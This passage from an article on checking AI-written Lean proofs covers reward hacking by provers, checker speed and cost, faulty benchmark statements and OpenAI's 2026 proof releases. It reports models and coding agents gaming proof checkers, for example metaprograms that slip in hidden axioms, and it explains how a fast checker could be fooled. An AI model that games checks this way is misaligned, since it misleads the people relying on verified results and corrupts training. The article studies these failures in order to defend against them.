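Developers can also avoid most of the nine patterns by giving the model less to edit. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and Lean to prove that systems such as robots and aircraft stay stable or avoid unsafe states. Its agent may write only the body of each proof, while the definitions, hypotheses and statement remain fixed. An audit then rejects any proof that uses `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. Restricting edits this way suits short, self-contained proofs better than long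 ones that need their own definitions. The restriction also would not have prevented the fault in DeepSeek's proofs, which arose inside the proof body.

### Submissions from coding agents

The LongCat model was rewarded during training for each accepted proof. General coding agents have produced similar submissions when simply asked to solve a benchmark. *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark by Math Inc., contains theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD qualifying exam. According to Xin and colleagues, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions to it that built without errors but reached the goal through a workaround in the elaborator.

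One of these solutions was submitted as a proof of the Banach–Stone theorem, which concerns how far the continuous functions on a space determine the space. It contained a metaprogram that built an axiom declaration while Lean compiled the file, and the proof then used that axiom. The keyword `axiom` never appeared in the source, but the theorem's axiom list still includes the new axiom, so `verify_proof` rejects submissions like this.

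Xin and colleagues do not say how many submissions did this. The case matters mainly because an agent that writes a metaprogram to add an axiom would need only a small further step to write one that adds an unchecked theorem, which `verify_proof` would accept. Math Inc. tells users to check every proof with Comparator, which catches both. But its setup instructions pin Comparator to Lean 4.28.0, which predates the kernel fixes of summer 2026, and leave the second kernel off.

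In Patel's SafeVerify tests, the failure rate was 13% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6 of 45 compiled solutions for Sonnet), and 2% for GPT-5.1-Codex (2 of 92). The rate also varied between benchmarks. In one set of runs with Opus, 11 of 45 compiled solutions to miniF2F problems failed, compared with 2 of 48 on another benchmark.

Most of these failures came from `native_decide`, so they are weak evidence of cheating. Patel had not known about the tactic and thought a line in the prompt would have prevented its use. Many uses were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another case, the model answered a Putnam counting problem by having the computer test about a million pairs of sets. That answer may well be correct, but Patel pointed out that contestants could not have solved the problem that way.

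In August, Bodla and Yang (*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, 2026) found a more serious kind of unproved result. They ran three existing provers on several benchmarks without further training and audited the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some PutnamBench proofs from the smaller DeepSeek model compiled and passed the usual scan for `sorry`, yet depended on `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs found by independent sampling and 11 found by tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively.

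These counts are large for a benchmark on which the best prover in the same tests solved 26 of 659 problems, using tree search and 32 attempts per problem. Tree search directs more attempts to branches where earlier proofs compiled, so a fake proof that compiles could lead it to produce more fake proofs. But Bodla and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to tree search, and their numbers are too small to establish that it caused them.

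### Three checkers on 1,000 requests

Strict checks would have stopped nearly everything described so far, but they take time. Xin and colleagues measured this time by running `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator on 1,000 randomly chosen user requests to AXLE, each containing a formal statement and a candidate proof. All three tools ran on the same type of cloud server, with 16 virtual processors, and handled four requests at a time, with a limit of 600 seconds per request.

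| Tool | Median time | Requests per second | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

Much of the gap comes from replay and from reloading Mathlib for each request, both of which `verify_proof` avoids.

Strict checking slows a large batch less than a comparison of medians would suggest. Comparator's median time is 99 times that of `verify_proof`, but `verify_proof` handled only about 16 times as many requests per second. A few difficult proofs take every tool a long time and account for much of the total time. With four requests running at once, `verify_proof` handled 0.43 per second, which implies an average of about 9 seconds per request, far above its median. The throughput figures are therefore a better basis for planning a budget.

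`verify_proof` and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished, accepting 58 and rejecting 880. Comparator timed out on the other 62. `verify_proof` and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of 999. In the other seven, SafeVerify wrongly rejected the proof because of private helper lemmas, so these differences did not reveal any unsound verdicts.

`verify_proof` and SafeVerify agreed on 99.3% of the 999 submissions, but `verify_proof` accepted only 58, and SafeVerify rejected seven of those, or 12%. Someone grading a benchmark can resolve these seven cases by inspection. In training, the same rejections would leave about one valid proof in eight without a reward.

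The perfect agreement with Comparator is also weaker evidence than it seems. The concern with a fast checker is that it accepts proofs it should reject. The 880 shared rejections don't test for this, which leaves only the 58 shared acceptances as evidence. With no errors in 58 cases, the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. A trick that appeared in one request in 10,000 would probably be absent from the sample, but AXLE has handled more than 500 million requests across its tools.

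The requests also didn't test resistance to cheating. Xin and colleagues describe AXLE's users as cooperative, and a prover that had trained against `verify_proof` for thousands of steps would submit a different mix. For comparison, most of the LongCat model's proofs that passed its original checks were fake by step 100. Several of the researchers also work for the company that runs the service, and the requests come from an internal collection that outsiders can't rerun. None of this suggests that the measurements are wrong, but they show only that `verify_proof` is a good substitute for Comparator on AXLE's current traffic, not that it is safe to use as a reward.

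There is also evidence from outside the company that the two stricter tools agree. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests whether language models can prove conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Its agents had shell access to their own copy of Lean and could have tampered with it, so the benchmark recompiled their proofs in a clean container before running SafeVerify. As a cross-check, it then ran Comparator on every submission by Claude Opus 4.8 for 492 conjectures.

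Comparator accepted every solution that SafeVerify had accepted, except those to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. In one respect this is a better test than AXLE's traffic, because the agents had more opportunity to cheat. But Comparator and SafeVerify both replay the proof, so comparing them doesn't show how often a checker without replay would give the wrong result.

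### The cost of 100,000 attempts

At the throughputs in the AXLE study, checking 100,000 attempts on one similar server would take 65 hours with `verify_proof`, 260 hours (about 11 days) with SafeVerify and 1,068 hours (about six and a half weeks) with Comparator.

A staged scheme runs the fast check on everything and the strict check only on what passes. In the AXLE sample, `verify_proof` accepted about 5.8% of requests, so about 5,800 of the 100,000 attempts would go on to Comparator. Checking those would take 62 hours, bringing the total to 127 hours. That is about twice as long as running `verify_proof` alone and about an eighth as long as running Comparator on everything.

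The real cost would probably be lower still, because a staged scheme would run Comparator only on submissions that the fast check, `verify_proof`, had accepted. `verify_proof` accepted at most 59 of the 1,000 requests, and Comparator reached a verdict on 58 of those, so at least 61 of Comparator's 62 timeouts were on submissions that `verify_proof` had rejected.

The saving depends on the fast check rejecting most attempts. The next table uses the same speeds from the AXLE study but takes two acceptance rates from the LongCat experiment, those of the retrained model and the cheating model under the original checks.

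| Scheme | Share passing the fast check | Hours on one server |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` alone | any | 65 |
| SafeVerify alone | any | 260 |
| Comparator alone | any | 1,068 |
| `verify_proof`, then Comparator | 5.8% | 127 |
| `verify_proof`, then Comparator | 68.6% | 798 |
| `verify_proof`, then Comparator | 97.6% | 1,107 |

As a prover improves, more of its attempts reach the strict check, so checking takes more compute. If the prover learns to fool the fast check, almost every attempt passes it, and running both stages takes more compute than running Comparator alone. A sharp rise in the strict checker's workload is therefore a warning sign, like the surge that alerted the LongCat team.

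These hours are rough estimates. The study ran only four requests at once on a 16-processor machine, so a developer could probably check proofs faster on the same hardware. Proof length also varies between projects. The ratios between the tools are more reliable than the totals. Spreading the work over 100 servers would cut even six and a half weeks to about 11 hours.

### When a strict rejection comes too late

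Checking in stages, with a fast check first and a strict check at the end, works well for a benchmark because the strict check decides the final score and nobody acts on the fast check's mistakes before then. *h1* (2026) describes an automated prover that works this way. The system re-checks the theorem's statement at every iteration so that the prover can't end up proving an easier theorem. While exploring, the prover may leave gaps with `sorry` or use `native_decide` to gather evidence. SafeVerify then replays the final proof and rejects it if either remains.

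During its search for long proofs, LongCat-Flash-Prover turns lemmas it has already proved into axioms to save space in the model's context. An allowlist of the three standard axioms would reject these drafts even though the lemmas have proofs. The strict check should therefore run on the assembled proof, after the lemmas' real proofs have replaced the axioms.

Benchmarks with few submissions can run Comparator on every one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accepts a proof of one of its conjectures only if Comparator does, because an agent could otherwise modify its own copy of Mathlib, Lean or the statement. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, gives each agent a disposable copy of a Comparator project. The agent can read the challenge and the build settings, but only its submission file and an optional folder of helper files count towards the grade. The project uses Lean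 4.32.2, which has the July fix for nested types but not the August repair to recursors.

Training is different because the verdict changes the model. Suppose a developer rewards every proof that `verify_proof` accepts, and runs Comparator overnight to decide which proofs to publish:

1. By chance, the model writes a metaprogram that adds an unchecked theorem.
2. `verify_proof` accepts the proof, because it does not replay declarations.
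3. The model receives the full reward, and training makes similar outputs more likely.
4. Comparator rejects the proof that night, and the developer leaves it out of the published results.
5. The next day the model produces more proofs of the same kind and receives more rewards.

The published proofs would all be valid, and the developer might not notice a problem until the number of confirmed proofs began to fall. By then, much of the training would have reinforced a trick. The strict check protects readers of the results, but it doesn't improve the model's training unless its rejections affect the reward.

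The most direct remedy is to withhold the reward until the strict check has finished. DeepSeek's training rounds contained 8,192 attempts each. At the acceptance rate in the AXLE sample, about 475 of those would need Comparator. On 100 servers, the fast check would take about three minutes and Comparator about three more. At the retrained LongCat model's acceptance rate, Comparator would take 36 minutes. A few slow proofs could delay the round further, since single checks in the AXLE study took up to ten minutes.

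Large training runs often keep generating proofs while the model's weights change, so a late verdict applies to output from an older version of the model. The LongCat team already had to limit the influence of such outdated samples because they can make training unstable. A developer who can't wait could use SafeVerify for the reward instead. It replays proofs, so it would catch the unchecked theorem, and it handled about four times as many requests per second as Comparator.

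Another option is to run Comparator on a random sample of the accepted proofs. If 1% of them are fake, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Comparator can check that many on one server in a little over three hours. Sampling would have to be frequent, because by step 100, only about 20 steps after the surge, the LongCat model was getting fake proofs accepted for 70% of its problems.

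Sampling reveals that something is wrong, but fake proofs outside the sample are still rewarded. The developer has to find the trick, add a check for it to the reward, and go back to an earlier version of the model, as the LongCat team did. After retraining, 29% of the LongCat model's proofs that passed the old checks still failed the new one, so it is probably worth going back to a version from before the first visible sign of trouble.

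## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A pass from Comparator means at most that a submission proves the theorem in the challenge file. If that theorem misstates the intended result, the statements will still match and every kernel will still accept a valid proof. Lean can't detect the mistake because the intended meaning exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the mathematics it should express.

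### Subtraction that stops at zero

One benchmark problem gives the formula P = t² − 12t + 180 for days 1 to 6 and asks on which day P equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, in their audit of Lean benchmarks, quote a formal version that amounts to this:

```lean
theorem day (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := sorry
```

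The theorem is false, although it looks like a direct transcription. The type `ℕ` has no negative numbers, so subtraction there stops at zero, and 2 − 3 is 0. Lean does the subtraction before the addition. On all six days t² is smaller than 12t, so the subtraction gives 0 and P is 180. On day 2 the right side of the `↔` is therefore true and the left side is false, so no prover can prove the theorem.

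Changing `ℕ` to `ℤ`, the integers, repairs the statement. So does writing `t^2 + 180 - 12*t`, although this equals the original expression in ordinary algebra.

In another of their examples, the same convention reverses the answer. The problem is to compare the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, and N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. In `ℕ`, however, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so N loses 1 and 2 and becomes a proper subset of M. The Lean theorem still states that M is a proper subset of N, which is now false.

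A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib supplies a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves an operation undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. These defaults do not make Lean inconsistent, but they can make a claim provable that is false in ordinary mathematics. For example, it can be proved in Lean that 1/x = 0 has a real solution, because x = 0 satisfies it.

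### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults of this kind in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their checkers are Lean metaprograms that examine elaborated statements. For a subtraction a − b in `ℕ`, a checker tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b ≤ a, and for a division, that the divisor is not zero. It reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. Other checkers look for values that refute the theorem, or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

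The team ran these checkers on 13 variants of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. The team counts 398 of these as proven, meaning that a machine can check the evidence. The table lists some of the variants.

| Variant | Problems | Findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
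| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's early version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's current version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing findings by problems does not give an error rate. The totals count many problems more than once, since seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same formal statements split differently. One problem can also produce several findings, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems.

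A finding may also be a false alarm. For example, the checker may warn about division by zero even though the divisor's type allows only positive numbers, because that guarantee is inside the type's definition. When the team inspected 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 13 were harmless. The raw number of findings is also a poor measure of quality. The current version of Yang's miniF2F, which includes corrections to the statements, has more findings than the early version but fewer proven faults.

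Of the 398 findings, 199 are axioms declared in ProverBench's files. An axiom in a problem file is a defect, but it doesn't show that the problem is false or impossible. The paper quotes one axiom stating that if a is greater than −1, then −a/(1 + a) is also greater than −1, which is true and easy to prove. The 79 counterexamples are stronger evidence, because each one refutes a statement.

The checkers also miss faults that can't be detected from the formal statement alone. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality. Language models can compare the formal statement with the original wording, but in the team's tests they raised too many false alarms to be used alone. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found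 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better.

People, including the auditors, also misjudge statements. The auditors list an exercise about linear maps as faulty because the Lean version omits the assumption of finite dimension, and they wrongly claim that the result can fail without it. The proof needs only a complement to the map's null space, and Lean's axiom of choice guarantees one in any dimension. The Lean theorem is therefore true, though more general than the exercise.

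Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark authors to turn off Lean's `autoImplicit` setting, which could catch some faults much earlier. When the setting is on and a language model mistypes a variable's name while translating a problem, Lean can treat the mistyped name as a new variable instead of reporting an error.

### Faults that lower and raise scores

To see how faults affect scores, the team took 20 problems with proven faults from four datasets and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B then attempted both versions. Neither solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but DeepSeek-Prover solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover solved two.

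Impossible problems lower a prover's score because they count towards the total but cannot be solved. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 problems are impossible and a prover solves 60, it has solved two thirds of the solvable problems but scores only 60%. The experiment could not have shown the opposite effect, since all 20 original statements were unprovable. Twenty problems are also too few to estimate reliably how much a whole benchmark's scores would change.

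Other faults raise scores by making a problem too easy. An early version of CombiBench included a problem about an infinite word that repeats with a minimal period N. The formal hypothesis required that no number smaller than N be a period. Zero is smaller than N, and in Mathlib's definition zero is a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places doesn't change it. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, so a prover can derive `False` in a few lines and solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

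CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the problem. Before the correction, a strict checker would not have helped, because the contradiction was in the trusted statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that the provers they tested scored lower on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet, whose statements were sometimes too weak. Since the two effects can partly cancel out, a plausible overall score does not show that a benchmark is sound. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers often don't report which version of a benchmark they used.

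### Axioms and placeholders in problem files

If a problem file contains an axiom, a prover can cite it, and the usual allowlist will then reject the proof even if the rest of it is sound. A checker that also permits the problem's own axioms will accept the proof, but the result is then only as reliable as those axioms. The simplest remedy is to keep axioms out of problem files, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend.

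Most benchmark authors end each problem with `sorry`. This carries the risk that Mario Carneiro raised in the 2025 discussion of an official checker, because a solver working in the same file can cite the problem as its own solution:

```lean
theorem problem (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := sorry

theorem solution (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := problem n
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore advise authors to use `proof_wanted` instead, a command that checks that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment:

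```lean
proof_wanted problem (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n
```

The name `problem` then refers to nothing, and the attempted solution fails with an error.

Using `proof_wanted` does stop a solution from citing the unproved statement, but `#print axioms solution` would also have revealed the citation by listing `sorryAx`. The change therefore mainly protects pipelines that don't check axioms, and those have more serious problems. The team also claims that `proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide`. This is true only of the problem file, because a solver still has to write an ordinary theorem and can use `native_decide` in its proof.

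The advice also conflicts with the strictest checks. SafeVerify and Comparator look up the target theorem by name in a compiled file, but `proof_wanted` does not add the theorem to that file. A benchmark that follows the advice would need a second copy of each problem, ending in `sorry`, for the checker.

Another recommendation in the same paper avoids most of this. The author can define the problem as a proposition without claiming that it holds:

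```lean
def Problem : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, n < 2 ^ n
```

A solver can't cite this as a fact, and the definition stays in the environment, where a checker can compare it. Carneiro preferred this form. It seems the best of the three for a new benchmark, although a Comparator challenge would still need a theorem that ends in `sorry`.

### Erdős problem 124

A surprisingly easy proof can be the first sign that a statement is wrong. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 on its own. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than what Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, so a checker would not have rejected it, but it did not settle the problem Erdős intended.

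Work on formalising Erdős problems exposed other mistakes. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that AI provers can detect faulty statements effectively. This works when the fault makes a problem trivial or false. A statement that is slightly too weak but still hard would probably go unnoticed, because its proof would look like an achievement.

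### Agreeing on the statement first

Boris Alexeev, who had used Aristotle to formalise solutions to about ten Erdős problems, thought in December 2025 that wrong formal statements were the biggest problem when nobody was trying to cheat. He was discussing amateurs, mathematicians and AI systems that claim new results based on a Lean file. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked the Lean community to publish challenge files for many open problems, so that everyone would have the same formal statement to prove before a proof arrived. Rute acknowledged that the published statement could be wrong, but people would have time to inspect it without being influenced by a claimed proof.

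Two public collections came close to this. One contains the Millennium Prize problems, and the other, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, covers a much wider range. Rute objected that both used a lot of material from outside Mathlib. To know what a theorem means, a reader then has to inspect that material as well.

Joseph Myers thought the solution was to move the missing definitions into Mathlib, where more people would examine and use them. At the time, Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of Lean intended for Mathlib. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was paying for roughly this work, starting with difficult definitions that many Erdős problems share, such as planar graphs. Myers noted that each definition needs enough theorems about it to show that it means what its author intended.

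Rute had suggested something similar in September, in the discussion of large AI-generated projects. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalisation project, had tested its definitions much as programmers test code, by proving theorems that only the correct definition would satisfy. An AI system can write the proofs of these theorems, since the kernel checks them, and a person then needs to read only their statements. A simpler test would have exposed the CombiBench problem: trying to give one example of a word that met all its hypotheses would have failed, because no such word exists.

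Elliot Glazer wanted each open problem in a standalone file that anyone, including amateurs and professional referees, could paste into Lean's online editor. A referee reviewing a paper that leaves the proof of a technical lemma to Lean may not know what still needs checking, and Glazer doubted there was better advice than to consult a Lean expert.

Timothy Chow proposed treating famous conjectures separately from lemmas in new preprints. Many people know what a famous conjecture says and can inspect one formal version of it. An ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a new preprint, even if the author was honest and helpful. Chow was inclined to set this harder case aside for now.

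Lean's developers follow much of this advice in running their public leaderboard. They review new problems before adding them, and prefer ones that need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of further setup. This works for a selected set of problems, most of which already have known solutions, but it doesn't help with a large batch of new theorems that arrive with their own formal statements.

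### The Lean proofs from OpenAI

OpenAI released a first set of such theorems on 1 August 2026: ten results by an internal model, with a Lean proof of each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, the repository includes Comparator challenges and a list of the main declarations and axioms, so outsiders can repeat the check. The repository lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that AI agents did the reviewing. If OpenAI also wrote the challenge files, Comparator can confirm the proofs but provides no independent evidence that the statements are right.

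The next release, on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether smooth solutions always exist or can break down. Formalising and verifying the proof took 17 hours with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* identifies the two main theorems in its Lean files with statements C and D of the official problem. Both allow a smooth outside force on the fluid, which people who read only the headlines might not expect.

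This is the easier of Chow's two cases, because the official wording had been public since 2000 and many mathematicians could compare the formal theorems with it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but the check does not show that the written proof is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean files and found that they contain different proofs. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is. One of their examples is a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The extra derivative exists because the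 functions are smooth, and Lean's proof evidently didn't need the sharper estimate. But the cited Lean theorem does not confirm the estimate printed in the paper.

In a second example, a bound on a term involving pressure, both the bound and the argument for it differ between the two versions.

A much smaller case shows why a translation can differ from its source in this way. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to translate that proof into Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted.

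They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics correctly. That claim is about all possible texts, and a person can still compare one paper with one set of Lean files. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes the company's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, or reuse its lemmas, have to check it themselves.

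On 6 October OpenAI published a far larger collection, 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It posted them on GitHub with Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The rest have only a written argument. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

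OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians, about how to release the work. The panel has not endorsed the findings, according to reports cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that nobody had independently verified the claims. No independent check of the October Lean files has come to light since, though one may exist.

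Rerunning those files through Comparator with a second kernel would be the easy part of such a check. Someone would also have to read each formal theorem and judge whether it matches the manuscript. Some of the results concern famous conjectures, but many presumably fall into Chow's harder category, where few people know the subject well enough to notice a missing hypothesis.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. On 29 October, at a meeting at the Royal Society in London, Kevin Buzzard complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.
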